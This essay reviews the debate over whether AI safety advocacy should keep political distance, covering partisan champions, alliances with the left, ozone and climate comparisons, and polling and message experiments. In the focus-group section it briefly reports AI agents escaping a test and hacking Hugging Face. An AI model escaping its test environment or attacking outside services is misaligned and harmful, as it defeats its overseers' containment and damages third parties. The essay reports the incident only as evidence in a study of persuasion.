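The advice to keep political distance assumes that people assign AI safety to a political side based on its advocates' allies, and that they notice when those advocates keep their distance. Hostile officials may not notice. David Sacks, for example, accused Anthropic of trying to bring in woke AI soon after it had backed SB 53, which had no rules on bias. Distance also helps most when politicians regard safety researchers as neutral experts, and Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that few still do. Policymakers have formed their own opinions about AI, so safety researchers who brief them now compete with other lobbyists and need allies and political capital.

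### One cause and no other

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay, begins with an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress, raises money to deflect the asteroid, and posts constantly about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are right, people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has attention left for zoning, and they will start to treat the asteroid as one more political cause.

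The author does not want AI safety to stay out of politics, which would be impossible for a movement that asks governments to limit computing power, impose liability on rich companies and sign treaties with rivals. The essay calls this "load-bearing" politics and everything else "hobby politics", such as opinions on immigration, feminism or housing. Each hobby opinion uses up credibility that the whole movement shares. The author proposes three rules:

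- Safety organizations should take no positions outside AI safety and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety itself.
- The more public a person's role in AI safety, the quieter they should be about their other causes.
- The movement should deliberately recruit champions on both the left and the right, because a message about everyone's survival will not protect it by itself.

The rules don't require anyone to change their views or give up a regulation they think necessary, but they are based on the assumption that outsiders take opinions on other subjects as a sign of insincerity. A reader of the essay doubted this. Richard Stallman, a free-software activist, posts about many subjects almost every day, yet the reader had never questioned that he considers climate change an existential threat. The essay's author replied that Stallman had repeatedly damaged his own causes by communicating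 badly, which is a somewhat different complaint from saying that he has too many causes.

A bigger difficulty is how to classify present-day harms. The essay's examples of hobby politics are all unrelated to AI. Biased hiring software is an AI problem, but a group does not obviously have to solve it to prevent extinction, so by the essay's test it is probably a second cause. Someone who expects catastrophe to come through a dictatorship that controls powerful AI would draw the line elsewhere, because limits on surveillance and corporate power would then be essential to preventing it. People therefore cannot use the test to settle how far AI safety should keep from AI ethics until they agree on how a catastrophe would happen.

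### Partisan champions

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (30 November 2026), Garrison Lovely argues against fearing partisan allies. He thinks it would be bad if the right became more hostile to AI safety, but he does not expect partisan support for a popular position to cause this. He argues that adopting such a position makes a politician look better without making the position look worse.

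Lovely's examples come from recent American politics. Trump retreated on tariffs and on what Lovely calls the occupation of Minneapolis, both unpopular policies, after fierce partisan criticism that hurt him and helped his opponents. Republican attacks on President Biden's handling of the border did not make Biden want a looser border. When Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' number plates, many right-wing social media users said they disliked him but agreed. Surveillance is a present-day harm, so this last example also suggests that concern about some of these harms crosses party lines more easily than concern about algorithmic bias does.

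Lovely concludes that AI safety should seek as many people with large audiences as it can, and many of the largest audiences are partisan. He wants support for right-wing groups too, and expects few organizations to refuse money because the donor also funds the other side. A freeze on frontier development would probably need Trump's support. Lovely thinks only heavy political pressure could win it, because Trump would fear the effect on the stock market.

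The argument assumes that AI safety is popular and that voters care enough about it to punish a politician. Its popularity depends on the policy. In a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution about AI, 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. A freeze is a much stronger policy, and Trump voters preferred a pause to continued development by only four points in Politico's September poll. Few voters named AI as their most important issue in the election.

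Lovely's evidence is anecdotal, and he chose cases that fit his argument. Gun control is a counterexample. In 2013, polls showed overwhelming support for wider background checks on gun buyers, but the bill failed in the Senate because a determined minority opposed it. The tariffs also differ from AI risk because they raised prices people were already paying. Still, conservatives sometimes agree with Sanders in public. In The Blaze's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a self-described advocate of limited government is surprised to share the senator's alarm. But a columnist who has thought about the subject may be less sensitive to party labels than a voter who has not.

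### Joining the left

In the discussion under the essay on second causes, another reader argued that AI safety had already kept too far from the left and had suffered as a result. In this reader's account, many people who worried about the danger were not particularly suspicious of the profit motive, so they joined AI companies to work on alignment. Those companies then raced one another and worked with the American government. The reader argued that people from the left would have distrusted the profit motive and worked against the companies from outside.

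The strongest version of the argument treats concentrated power as the central danger, as some researchers had proposed to unite AI ethics and AI safety. If the most likely route to disaster begins with a few people using AI to dominate everyone else, then techniques that make AI obey its owner could help those few people, and so could a treaty that reserves advanced AI for a few governments and firms. A movement used to asking who gains power from a policy might notice these risks sooner.

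*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) supports part of this diagnosis. Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI when he wrote it, called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking" because its members raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to prevent the release of some research and models, and recruit students. Their motives may be good, but outsiders cannot check them, so outsiders judge a policy by how it would change the balance of power and resist it on that basis. Ngo advised more work on informing the public and on mechanisms that keep power from becoming concentrated, neither of which requires a political party.

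Joining the left also depends on the left accepting how powerful AI could become. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes many left-wing writers as far from accepting this. The Nation has compared AI's knowledge to a calculator's. In autumn 2025, N+1 predicted that progress would stall, a few weeks before companies released three much stronger models. Someone who considers AI a fraud can support protecting workers whose managers replace them with it, but has no reason to support precautions against losing control of it.

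According to Transformer, part of the explanation is that researchers who expected fast progress moved to companies, where they could get computing power. Universities kept more of the sceptics, and the left listens mainly to universities. Technology investors had also spent years promoting cryptocurrencies, which gave people a good reason to distrust the next promise. In reply to the article, a historian said that scholars in the humanities worry mainly about what chatbots do to students' education, whether or not the chatbots work well. But Bracy, writing as a progressive in *The Critics are Right*, accepted that the left risked losing the political argument over AI.

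The disbelief seems to be stronger among writers and academics than among voters, since most liberals in YouGov's 2026 poll worried about AI ending humanity. Left-wing politicians pose a different problem. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's proposal. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centres but declined to comment on halting AI itself. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on building data centres in three states. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* had already said in the spring that left-wing populism was not working out quite as people in AI safety had hoped.

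An alliance may therefore give people in AI safety help with demands that are not their own. Leicht similarly argues in *The Flood* that the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws was good at blocking legislation, but its members agreed on too little for it to be easily turned to another purpose. The essay on second causes makes a simpler objection, that Republicans will hold the presidency until at least the 2028 election and many people in AI safety do not think the problem can wait.

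### What climate change and the ozone layer teach

Supporters of political distance often compare AI with climate change and ozone depletion. American parties became deeply divided over climate change but not over ozone. Ronald Reagan's administration helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase down ozone-depleting chemicals, and the Senate approved it without a dissenting vote.

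The table compares ozone, climate and AI safety using the four partisan triggers from Jacobson and colleagues, who did not study ozone or climate.

| Trigger | Ozone layer | Climate change | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the problem | Certain chemicals increase the risk of skin cancer | Most energy use warms the planet | A few models have dangerous abilities, or companies are racing recklessly |
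| Policy tool | Phase out the chemicals | Carbon taxes, limits on drilling | Tests and incident reports, or a pause |
| Who takes part | Scientists, and manufacturers able to sell substitutes | Scientists and environmental groups against fossil-fuel companies | Researchers, parents, unions, and AI companies on both sides |
| Existing field of policy | Chemical safety and health | Energy and taxes | National security, consumer protection or control of large companies |

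The essay on second causes gives three reasons for the division over climate change. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened industries that then spent heavily to make the subject look left-wing. The proposed remedies resembled things the left already wanted, such as regulation and international coordination. Activists also took up many other causes, which confirmed the suspicion that climate policy was part of a package.

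If the activists had kept to one cause, the industries would still have had money to protect, and people who oppose taxes would still have had a reason to oppose a carbon tax. The timing also counts against the activists' behaviour as the main cause. The American parties were already far apart on climate by the late 2000s, about ten years before the Green New Deal joined climate policy to guarantees of jobs and health care, so bundling may have deepened the division but did not start it. A reader of the essay added that the pattern is not universal, because in Britain the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, split about evenly on climate action.

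The ozone comparison has its own limits. Clear evidence does not guarantee political agreement. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but the evidence of climate change also became stronger as the parties moved apart. The two problems differed much more in the cost of the remedy. For ozone, manufacturers could sell other chemicals, and most people's refrigerators and spray cans worked as before.

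Whether AI safety is more like the ozone treaty or carbon taxes depends on the remedy. Requiring companies to test models and report incidents is fairly cheap, and some AI companies support it, so it is more like the ozone treaty. A long pause would threaten enormous investments and leave companies with no substitute product to sell. It would probably meet the same kind of resistance as carbon taxes, even if nobody in AI safety ever mentioned race or inequality.

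Jacobson and colleagues describe another way to avoid a partisan dispute, "subsystem shopping". Because AI touches many fields, its regulators can choose the existing policy field in which a proposal has the best chance. The British government did something like this when it moved its institute from safety to security. But the researchers found that these opportunities narrowed as lobbying became better organized and lawmakers moved from mild measures to stronger ones. A later commenter on Ngo's essay is more pessimistic, arguing that American voters are now so thoroughly sorted by party that any AI question will polarize once it becomes important enough, unless the electoral system changes. If so, campaigners cannot get all the attention they need to pass laws without losing some of the agreement they had while few people were paying attention.

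### Experiments on party cues

A party cue is a signal that a party or its leader supports or opposes something. If voters form their views on AI by following such cues, Lovely's partisan champions could divide them. The public has few settled cues to follow so far. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump, 24 percent of people expected no difference on AI regulation, the largest share for any issue in the survey.

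The nearest experiment on AI appears in Toscano and Stone's *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption. They used one national sample and others from Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Michigan, Tennessee and Utah. Each respondent considered a local candidate whose party was chosen at random. The candidate held one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

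Support for liability helped candidates among both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about limits on state AI laws, but those in Michigan and Louisiana strongly disliked the limits. These results show how a candidate's position on AI affects votes, not how the candidate's party affects people's opinion of the position, which is what Lovely and his opponents disagree about. Toscano and Stone came close to testing that in another part of the survey, where respondents judged quotations about AI from public figures including Senator Josh Hawley and Sam Altman, but they removed the speakers' names to avoid bias. Showing the names to a random half of respondents would have measured the effect of the speaker.

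Research on other subjects gives Lovely some support. In a 2025 paper summarized in *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, the political scientist Rasmus Skytte found that party cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's views on policy. Earlier experiments, which used invented materials, had commonly found that people adopt their leaders' positions. A new subject such as AI could be different, because people who haven't formed an opinion have more reason to adopt their party's.

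Polls show a link between party and opinions of AI, but not what causes it. In a May survey reported by Axios (2026), 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their view of AI had become more positive in the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's enthusiasm might be reassuring his supporters. Republicans were also less likely than Democrats to expect AI to harm their careers and wages, which may equally explain the difference.

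### Messages that pair the two concerns

Campaigners also want to know whether talking about present-day harms makes people more or less receptive to warnings of catastrophe. The focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) come closest to answering this. In July and August, separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women recorded their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved to future catastrophes, and ended with six policies, such as federal tests of AI systems and incident reports.

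In the first round, the warnings of catastrophe relied on Musk, Altman and Amodei and did not convince conservatives. In the second, Engagious replaced them with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping a test and hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard about it. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says what had seemed like conjecture now seemed real. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about both present-day and future problems, although they preferred specific measures to "more regulation".

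Both rounds included the present-day harms, so those harms cannot explain the improvement by themselves. The result suggests that including a real incident helped, but this is uncertain because the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time. The firm also reported no sample size and had no group that heard about future risks alone. Anyone who wants to begin with present-day harms can therefore conclude only that doing so did not prevent conservatives from supporting safety measures. The harms in the script were also ones that worry both parties, and they did not include algorithmic discrimination.

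Trippenbach and colleagues used a better-controlled method on a different question. In October 2025 they showed each American respondent 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18, and asked which messages in each set were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, with children also near the top, and existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner could use these results to choose a single theme, but the study only compared themes with each other and never combined them. Even a message about jobs that won every comparison might not increase support for a law on loss of control.

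Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction also showed people one kind of harm at a time. A newer experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, ran from August to November 2026. It prompted people to think about AI through different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then to divide $100 among four organizations. It also asked about policies on inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The registration describes the plan but gives no results.

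None of these studies tests the pairing directly. A proper test would randomly assign Republicans to read about loss of control alone, alongside racial bias in hiring, or alongside harm to children, and then ask all of them about the same incident-reporting law. If support fell only when the text mentioned racial bias, that would be carry-over. If it fell in neither pairing, the case for distance would be much weaker. The test would need about 1,500 Republicans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 55 percent.

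### The cost of staying neutral

From the point of view of AI ethics, this whole discussion is flawed. A safety group that avoids racial bias because Republicans dislike the subject lets opponents of civil-rights rules decide what counts as political. The group gains a better chance of passing its bill, while the biased hiring program keeps rejecting applicants who never agreed to the tradeoff. Margaret Mitchell's 2023 remark that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people lack also applies. The tactic may also reward hostility. If attacking a subject is enough to make campaigners drop it, opponents can use the same method against loss of control, which Trump has already called a hoax.

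Closer ties with the left would not necessarily satisfy these critics. When Sanders held a panel on the existential threat of AI, Bender and Hanna, who dispute that the threat is real, treated the panel in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) as a stage in his descent into "doomerism".

The best reply is that the choice is political but justified as a division of labour. A small organization cannot work on every harm, and a group that works on pandemics is not approving of discrimination in hospitals. If adding rules on bias would stop a bill on catastrophic risk from passing, the applicants would gain nothing from the addition and, like everyone else, would lose any protection the bill would have given them. The group's silence about bias harms the applicants only if speaking up could have gained them something.

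This defence works only while the group leaves other people's protections alone. SB 1047 met that condition because it left California free to pass separate bills on discrimination. Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is more doubtful, since it might stop states from requiring developers to test models for racial bias before release. A safety group that accepted such a clause to win Republican votes would be trading away other people's protections.

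A group can also acknowledge a complaint without campaigning on it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* criticizes people in AI safety who respond to anger about data centres mainly by correcting the facts, because doing so makes them sound as if they think the public is stupid. They could correct a false claim about water use and still agree that companies show little concern for the towns where they build. Before supporting a federal bill, they could also ask civil-rights groups which state laws its preemption clause would override.
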